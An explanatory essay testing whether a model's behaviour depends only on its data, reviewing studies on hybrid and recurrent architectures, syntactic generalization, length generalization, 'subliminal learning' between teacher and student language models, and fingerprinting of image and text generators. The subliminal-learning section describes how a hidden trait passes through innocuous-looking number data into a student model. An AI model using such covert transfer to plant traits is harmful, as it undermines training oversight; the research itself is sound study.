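- On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from two documents, the transformer scored 48.6 and the hybrid 42.2. The researchers suggest that unrelated documents in the prompt confused the hybrid's recurrent state. But in another version of the test, with different distracting paragraphs, the hybrid did better.
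- On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the hybrid scored 83.2 and the transformer only 7.3. The transformer tended to copy the answer from the example in the prompt instead of working out the new one.

The transformer's failure on the second task shows that its ability to copy can also cause errors.

A later study, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), examined how much full attention a hybrid needs. It tested models that combine full attention with linear attention, which uses less compute and has a fixed-size memory. It varied the number of linear layers per full-attention layer from three to 24 and kept everything else the same. It reports that some hybrids match transformers on recall while storing much less about earlier tokens.

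The choice of test matters here too. Among the study's models with 340 million parameters, three hybrids and a model with no full attention averaged between 44.1% and 44.8% on standard tests. These small differences don't show that full attention is unnecessary, because the models were too small to show much recall.

The full-attention and linear layers in a hybrid may also depend on each other. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the full-attention layers retrieve earlier information, while the linear layers help determine what to look for. A hybrid may therefore reach the same answer as a transformer in a different way.

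### Sentences that fit two rules

A network with plenty of memory can still learn the wrong rule if the training data don't rule it out. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested this by training networks to turn English statements into questions. For a simple sentence, the network only has to move one word:

*The zebra does chuckle.* → *Does the zebra chuckle?*

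This example fits two rules. One is based on grammatical structure and moves the auxiliary verb (such as "do" or "does") of the main clause. The other is based on word order and moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle":

- Grammatical structure: *Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?*
- Word order: *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?*

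McCoy and colleagues left all questions of this kind out of the training data, so both rules fit it perfectly. They then checked the first word of each question to see which rule the networks had learned.

They tested three kinds of recurrent network: a simple one, the GRU and the LSTM. The GRU and LSTM have additional mechanisms that control what the network remembers. Each kind came in three versions, one without attention, one that chose which words to attend to without checking what they were, and one that took the words themselves into account. The researchers trained every version 100 times. The table gives the median share of questions that began with the grammatically correct word:

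| Network | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Most networks tended to follow the word-order rule, but two versions tended to follow the grammatical rule. Attention based on content instead of location made the simple network more likely to follow the grammatical rule, but it made the GRU less likely to.

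Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM came from the range of values each can hold in memory. A GRU's values stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow beyond that range, which makes it easier to count words. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its score with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%.

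Random seeds also had a large effect on some architectures. Simple networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% depending on the seed, a wider gap than that between the median scores of most pairs of architectures. One therefore couldn't predict which rule such a network would learn from the data and architecture alone.

#### When the networks agreed anyway

Ambiguous data don't always make architectures disagree. In a second experiment, the networks had to change sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra" and become "swims", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "yaks", would choose "swim". The training data again fit both rules.

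All eight versions that learned this task followed the nearest noun at least 96% of the time. Since nothing in the data favored this rule, the networks must have shared a bias toward it.

One design relied on grammatical structure on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It processed each sentence as a tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into clauses. The researchers gave it the correct tree for every sentence, an advantage the other networks lacked. But an ordinary GRU given the same information, as brackets in the text, scored only 35% and 0%. The correct trees also mattered, since the tree network's scores fell to 5% and 7% with incorrect ones.

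#### What happens when the data settle the question

McCoy and colleagues then added questions to the training data that fit only one of the rules. Both an ordinary GRU and the tree network learned whichever rule the data supported, and always chose the right first word. The architecture had affected which rule a network learned only because the original data fit both rules.

These architectures can therefore differ greatly in these experiments and still agree closely on ordinary text. A large collection of English contains many kinds of sentences, some of which may rule out the word-order rule. The experiments used a 75-word vocabulary and deliberately excluded such sentences.

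Earlier training can also change which rule a network learns. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) cites later work that found that pretraining biases transformers toward grammatical structure. A bias that seems built into a pretrained model's architecture may therefore come from its pretraining data.

### Patterns that continue beyond the training data

Even a simple pattern is ambiguous if the training examples stop at a certain length. A network trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols could fit them perfectly by learning either the general rule or a rule that fails on longer strings.

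Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks of this kind. The training strings had at most 40 symbols, and the test strings had between 41 and 500. The researchers reported the best result for each architecture across ten seeds and various settings, because they wanted to know whether it could learn the general rule at all. The "tape" network in the table is a recurrent network with a separate memory that it can write to and read from:

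| Task | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Tape network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 50% |
| Arithmetic with remainders | 100% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 20% |
| Sort the symbols | 28% | 99% | 92% | 71% | 20% |
| Reverse the string | 62% | 61% | 62% | 100% | 50% |
| Write the string twice | 50% | 58% | 53% | 100% | 50% |

The first task is easy for a recurrent network, which only has to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even and switch its answer at every 1. The transformer processes all the symbols at once and has no such running record. It did hardly better than chance on longer strings.

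Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because longer strings contain positions absent from the training data. The transformers' activations for strings of 50 symbols resembled those for 40, but at 150 symbols they were completely different. The transformers failed on most of the tasks with each of five ways of representing positions.

The researchers generated new strings throughout training, but this additional data of the same kind did not help. They also made sure that the networks were large enough to fit the training data. The architectures had the same data, and enough of it to learn the training task, but clearly behaved differently on other inputs. The theory behind Betker's claim does not rule this out, since it applies only to inputs like those in training.

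A transformer may still be able to learn these rules. The Kempner Institute's transformers copied strings far longer than those in their training data, while those of Delétang and colleagues did little better than chance at writing a string twice. This may be because the Kempner models produced one token at a time and could use what they had already written to find their place, but the models in Delétang and colleagues' main experiments had to produce the whole answer without seeing their earlier outputs. If so, how a model generates its answer can matter as much as whether it uses attention or recurrence.

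### Traits that pass between related models

A model's starting weights can also affect what it learns from a dataset. The clearest example in language models comes from *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 study by Cloud and others, in which one model, the teacher, produced training data for another, the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

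- The researchers tell the teacher to love cats, for example, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
- They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
- They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
- They ask the student for its favorite animal.

In many cases, the student named cats much more often than before, although the lists never mentioned animals. Cloud and others found this effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model, or closely matched ones. A base model here is the model before the researchers gave it the trait or trained it on the numbers.

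#### Why the starting weights matter

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the theoretical explanation. It is easiest to follow when the teacher is a slightly retrained copy of the student. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher the trait. Let J be the matrix describing how the model's outputs change when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

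If the student trains to match these outputs by reducing squared error, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. To check whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, we can multiply the two together:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. This is true whatever the outputs are about, including numbers. A student with unrelated weights has a different matrix, and matching the same outputs could move it toward the trait, away from it, or neither.

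Later results were mostly consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models, and none of the six combinations showed clear transfer. With an OLMo teacher, for example, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit on transferring a skill between models. A teacher model learned to count letters and then answered unrelated questions. A Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, but a Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

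#### Separating weights, data and architecture

Tang and colleagues found that the rule has exceptions. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in their original random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also tested transfer between Pythia and OLMo. In the table, a student shows transfer if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any of the control students did:

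| Teacher and student | Students showing transfer | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same original weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different original weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different original weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so it doesn't require the two models to have the same weights. But it was much weaker between different models. The medians for those pairs overstate the typical effect because they exclude students that showed no transfer.

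These results count against the claim that a model's behavior depends on "nothing else" but its dataset, even if the dataset includes the base model's training data. The models in the third row have the same architecture and learned from the same text in the same order. They differ only in their initial random weights, and that difference was enough to remove most of the transfer.

These results don't test architecture alone, because the architecture is the same in the first four rows. When the original weights already differed, also changing the architecture did not clearly reduce transfer further. Comparing Pythia with OLMo doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because their training data also differed and both are transformers.

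In similar experiments with OLMo models, the training data mattered at least as much as the original weights. The median increase was 3.4 points for models that shared only their training data and 2.1 points for models that shared only their original weights. This fits Betker's view better, though the increase was much larger, 9.6 points, for models that shared everything.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The student can therefore learn a preference partly from how often certain numbers appear, but the effect of those frequencies depends on the student's weights.

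Training settings can change a model's behavior even when the data, architecture and starting weights are all fixed. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, with more added at higher rank. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256.

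The figure also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, it fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard introductory instruction used in training.

Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of the model's weights, and concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Both groups found that the training settings strongly affected how much of the trait a student acquired.

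## Can the architecture be identified from a model's outputs?

Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, but a program may still be able to tell which model made which picture. A consistent trace that identifies the model is called a fingerprint. Researchers study fingerprints mainly to trace faked images to their source. A fingerprint can come from the architecture, the training data or one network's particular weights, and only fingerprints that come from the architecture are relevant to Betker's claim.

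### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

Many image generators make a coarse picture and then enlarge it, a step called upsampling. One way to double the length of a row of pixels is to insert a zero after every value and then smooth the row to fill the gaps. A uniform gray row with a brightness of 100 becomes

100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, …

The smoothing filter replaces each value with a weighted sum of that value and its two neighbors. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, every gap becomes 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, and the row is uniform again. But a network learns its weights from examples, so they are rarely exact. With weights of 0.495, 1 and 0.495, the gaps become 99:

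100, 99, 100, 99, 100, 99, …

These stripes repeat every two pixels across the whole picture. Nobody would notice them by eye, but they produce a sharp peak at 1/2 cycle per pixel in the image's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly the image repeats at each rate. With weights a, 1 and a, the stripes rise and fall around the average by (1 − 2a)/2 times the original brightness, so they vanish only if a is exactly 0.5. Enlarging by a factor of four can leave a pattern that repeats every four pixels, with peaks at multiples of 1/4. The architecture therefore determines where peaks can appear, while their strength depends on training.

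Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, found such peaks in latent diffusion models, which generate a small compressed image and then enlarge it with a decoder. For each model, they took 1,000 images, subtracted a denoised copy of each to remove the visible content, and averaged the spectra of what was left. Two models that enlarge by a factor of four had peaks at multiples of 1/4, although one was trained on ImageNet and the other on portraits. A third model, which enlarges by a factor of eight, had peaks at multiples of 1/8.

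These peaks probably identify the decoder rather than the whole architecture. DiT removes noise with a transformer but also has a decoder, so a DiT and a U-Net with the same decoder might produce the same peaks.

Some generators leave much weaker traces. An earlier paper by Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), found strong peaks in images from Stable Diffusion and two other diffusion models, but only weak ones in images from ADM and DALL·E 2.

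Training data can leave similar patterns. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which creates a faint grid. Corvi and colleagues (2023) found this grid in pictures from two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs that were all JPEGs of the same quality. The same two architectures did not produce it when trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels could therefore come from either the decoder or the data.

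People can also add such traces deliberately. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Yu and others that adds artificial fingerprints to a generator's training images. The trained generator then reproduces these fingerprints in the images it makes.

### Architecture, data or seed?

In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) compared 20 sets of GAN images from three architectures, along with photographs from two cameras. They estimated each source's fingerprint by subtracting the visible content from 512 images and averaging what remained. They then matched each of 488 new images per source to the closest fingerprint. This identified the right source 90.3% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing.

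Fingerprints of networks with the same architecture were weakly correlated, which suggests that architecture has some effect. But the method could also distinguish networks with the same architecture and different training data.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, changed one factor at a time. They trained a CNN to identify the source of an image, with real photographs as one of the possible answers:

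| What differed between the GANs | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on bedrooms | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (four designs) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 20% |
| Training images (one design) | 99.5% | 97.7% | about 9% |
| Random seed (one design, ten seeds) | 99.1% | 97.0% | 9% |

In the second row, some training sets differed from a common base set of 100,000 images by only one image. Two networks trained with the same data and seed were indistinguishable.

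The 99.4% accuracy across four architectures in the first row doesn't show that architecture leaves a trace. The classifier had examples from only one trained network of each design on each dataset, and the last row shows that a new seed alone gives a network a recognizable fingerprint, so the classifier may have learned to recognize those particular networks. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024) compares recognizing an architecture to recognizing a camera model, and treats identifying one trained network as a separate, harder task.

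### Recognizing an architecture in new networks

An experimenter can check whether a classifier recognizes the architecture, rather than a particular trained network, by training it on outputs from one network of each architecture and testing it on outputs from others. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this with four GAN designs in *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (2022).

They first divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and trained each classifier on patches from a single position. A classifier trained to distinguish four architectures was more than 90% accurate at every position in the grid. One trained to distinguish four networks with different seeds did well at the position it was trained on and much worse elsewhere. This suggests that architecture leaves the same trace across the whole image, while the trace left by particular weights varies with position.

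Yang and colleagues used this difference to design a new classifier, DNA-Det. It first learns to recognize 170 kinds of image processing, such as particular strengths of blurring and resizing, because these resemble the operations inside a generator. It then learns to give similar internal representations to patches from the same architecture, wherever they come from in the image. The table shows its accuracy after training on images from GANs that generate faces, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

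| Source of the test images | Yu and colleagues' classifier | DNA-Det |
|---|---|---|
| The same networks | 98.9% | 100% |
| New seeds (one design only) | 83.5% | 99.99% |
| Networks with a different training loss | 87.1% | 99.5% |
| The same networks after further training on other faces | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| Networks trained on bedrooms | 38.5% | 95.0% |

When Yang and colleagues trained both classifiers on images from bedroom GANs and tested them on images from face GANs, DNA-Det scored 83.5% and the older classifier scored 21.9%. The older classifier had apparently learned mostly to recognize particular networks and the content of their pictures.

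These results are good evidence that architecture itself leaves a trace, since DNA-Det found it in networks with new seeds and new training data. Betker's "nothing else" is therefore false, as worded, for these GANs. But the trace is a faint pattern in the pixels, which matters much less to most users than what a picture shows. The experiment also doesn't compare CNNs with transformers, since the four designs differ mainly in how they enlarge images and arrange their layers.

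DNA-Det tended to confuse two GANs with the same upsampling method but different blocks of layers, and two with the same blocks but different upsampling. A fingerprint may therefore combine traces from several parts of the design, so GANs that share one part can look alike.

In a larger test with 59 GANs from ten architectures, DNA-Det identified the architecture with 92.9% accuracy on networks trained on different kinds of pictures. The researchers counted versions of one design with different output sizes as separate architectures because they have different numbers of layers.

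### What counts as a fingerprint?

Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, proposed a formal definition to replace the various measures in use. For a generated image x, let x* be the closest point to it among all possible real images. The artifact is the difference

a(x) = x − x*

and a model's fingerprint is the set of artifacts in all the images it can generate. A model that generated only perfectly realistic images would have no artifacts, so nobody could identify it this way.

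In practice, Song and colleagues take x* to be the nearest image in the training set, so the artifact measures originality as well as error. If a generator produces a convincing new face, the nearest training image shows someone else, and the difference between the two faces counts as an artifact. A diffusion model that only copied its training images would have no artifacts, and therefore no fingerprint.

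They tested the definition on GANs, VAEs, diffusion models and flow models, which turn noise into images through reversible steps. In each of their four benchmarks, all the generators had the same training data. The best version of their method identified an image's source 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 61% to 64% for the best earlier method. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which included 12 generators and real photographs, random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

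Yu and colleagues' classifier scored only about 62% on that benchmark, far below its results with four GANs. Yet its accuracy fell only to 60.5% when Song and colleagues trained it on images from the CIFAR-10 generators and tested it on images from generators trained on faces, whereas it nearly failed in Yang and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that GANs, VAEs and diffusion models differ from one another much more than four GANs do, so a classifier can find differences that don't depend on the data.

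Song and colleagues also grouped the artifacts by similarity and checked which design choices best matched the groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the upsampling method scored 0.643 and the type of training loss scored 0.611. The loss is part of the training procedure rather than the architecture, so identifying a generator trained on known data still doesn't show that its architecture made it identifiable.

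### Compression and resizing

Most images online have been through some compression or resizing, which can weaken fingerprints. Light JPEG compression hardly mattered in Marra and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 90.1%. Yu and colleagues applied much stronger changes to faces from their ten GANs with different seeds, then retrained the classifier on images altered in the same way:

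| Change to the images | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| Added noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| Blurring | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| Cropping and resizing | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| Random combination, including new lighting | 19.3% | 72.6% |

Compression and noise reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance before it was retrained. But much of the fingerprint must have survived, since the retrained classifier could use it.

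The traces of architecture were also fairly robust to changes in the images. Yang and colleagues included altered images in DNA-Det's training set, then tested it on similarly altered images from networks trained on a different dataset. DNA-Det was 76.4% accurate after JPEG compression and 59.5% accurate after a combination of changes.

Corvi and colleagues' 2022 paper tested the easier task of distinguishing generated images from real ones after resizing and compression. A detector trained on images from a latent diffusion model was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion, which has a very similar design. It was only about 53% accurate on ADM and about 50% on DALL·E 2, where guessing would give 50%. The traces the detector relied on survived resizing and compression, but they were specific to one family of designs.

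All these experiments used generators from 2023 or earlier, so their accuracies may not apply to current ones.

### Language models have recognizable styles

A classifier can also identify a language model from its choice of words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 responses from each to train a classifier based on LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent whole texts. When tested on another 1,000 responses from each, the classifier identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

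Much of the evidence was in word choice, because shuffling the words of each response barely reduced accuracy. For the chatbots, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. In a test on four smaller instruction-tuned models, prompting for plain text without lists or bold type reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Accuracy in identifying the source model stayed above 90% when another language model rephrased or translated the responses, and well above chance when it summarized them. Since rephrasing replaces many of the original words, the models must also differ in the content of their responses. For example, Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's explanations as more detailed and Claude's as more concise.

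#### Why this identifies a product

None of this identifies an architecture. Sun and colleagues point out that the models they tested are all transformers trained to predict the next token on largely overlapping data. Each developer makes its own choices about data, instructions and human feedback, and any of these choices could produce a recognizable style.

The most informative comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which the classifier told apart with 96.8% accuracy. The two have the same architecture and initial training, so the difference must come from the later training. Four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were much harder to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy on them was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%.

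The classifier also distinguished the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 87.3% accuracy, so these styles don't come only from later training. These models have somewhat different designs, but their training data differ too.

Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's text can inherit many of that model's idiosyncrasies. If a Mamba model were trained on ChatGPT's answers, a classifier might attribute its text to ChatGPT, even though the two have very different architectures.

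#### Holding the data fixed

A test of architecture would need text from models trained on the same data. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same web pages, with six seeds of each, so their models would be suitable. As Yang and colleagues did with GANs, an experimenter could train a classifier on text from five seeds of each architecture and test it on the sixth. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so any higher accuracy on the new seeds would have to come from the architectures or the training settings that go with them. A diffusion language model trained on the same pages could be a fourth class.

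Testing a model with well-chosen prompts may identify its architecture better than analyzing its writing style. For example, a model that can repeat a very long random string can't have a small fixed-size memory. Failing to repeat the string is weaker evidence that the model has such a memory, because some transformers also fail.

### Same content, different detail

A classifier can detect fingerprints in nearly identical pictures by combining very weak evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose two generators produce the same picture, but one adds the stripes from the earlier example, which make each pixel half a brightness level lighter or darker. Other fine detail varies by about 10 levels from pixel to pixel, so the stripes can't be detected from any single pixel.

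To look for them, a program can multiply the fine detail at each pixel by +1 or −1, following the stripes, and add up the results. If the stripes are present, each of N pixels adds 0.5 on average, for a total of 0.5·N. If the other detail is independent between pixels, it adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10·√N. The ratio of the two is

0.5·N / (10·√N) = 0.05·√N

For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, √N is 256 and the ratio is 12.8, so the program would almost never be wrong. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the ratio is 0.5, so the program would often be wrong. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' classifier was 99.2% accurate on GAN faces with patches of 24 by 24 pixels, but 13.4% accurate with patches of 3 by 3.

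Evidence accumulates in text as well. Two language models with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token make very similar predictions. But from a 500-token response, someone who knows both models' probabilities gets an average of 10 nats of evidence in favor of the model that generated it, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

Chatbots can therefore give similar answers and still have recognizable styles. *Machine individuality* (2026) measured how language models agree and differ when they rate words. The largest share of the variation in ratings, 32.1%, came from differences between words that the models agreed on. But each model also rated particular words differently from the others, and these deviations were consistent enough across rating scales to identify the model.

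The measures used to compare models therefore capture different levels of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | Whether two models are right and wrong on the same items |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | Which answer they give when both are wrong |
| Reproducibility score for diffusion models | Whether the same noise leads to recognizably the same picture |
| Correlation of log-probabilities | Whether the same words are likely or unlikely for both models |
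| Attribution accuracy | Whether any regular difference separates their outputs, however small |

The differences that make accurate attribution possible can be coarse as well as fine. Yu and colleagues shrank their GANs' faces to 8 by 8 pixels, which removes nearly all fine detail, and a classifier still identified which of the ten seeds each face came from 67% of the time. These GANs must also have differed in coarse features, such as colors or the placement of faces. The same test on diffusion models that produce matching pictures would show whether their remaining differences are only in fine detail.
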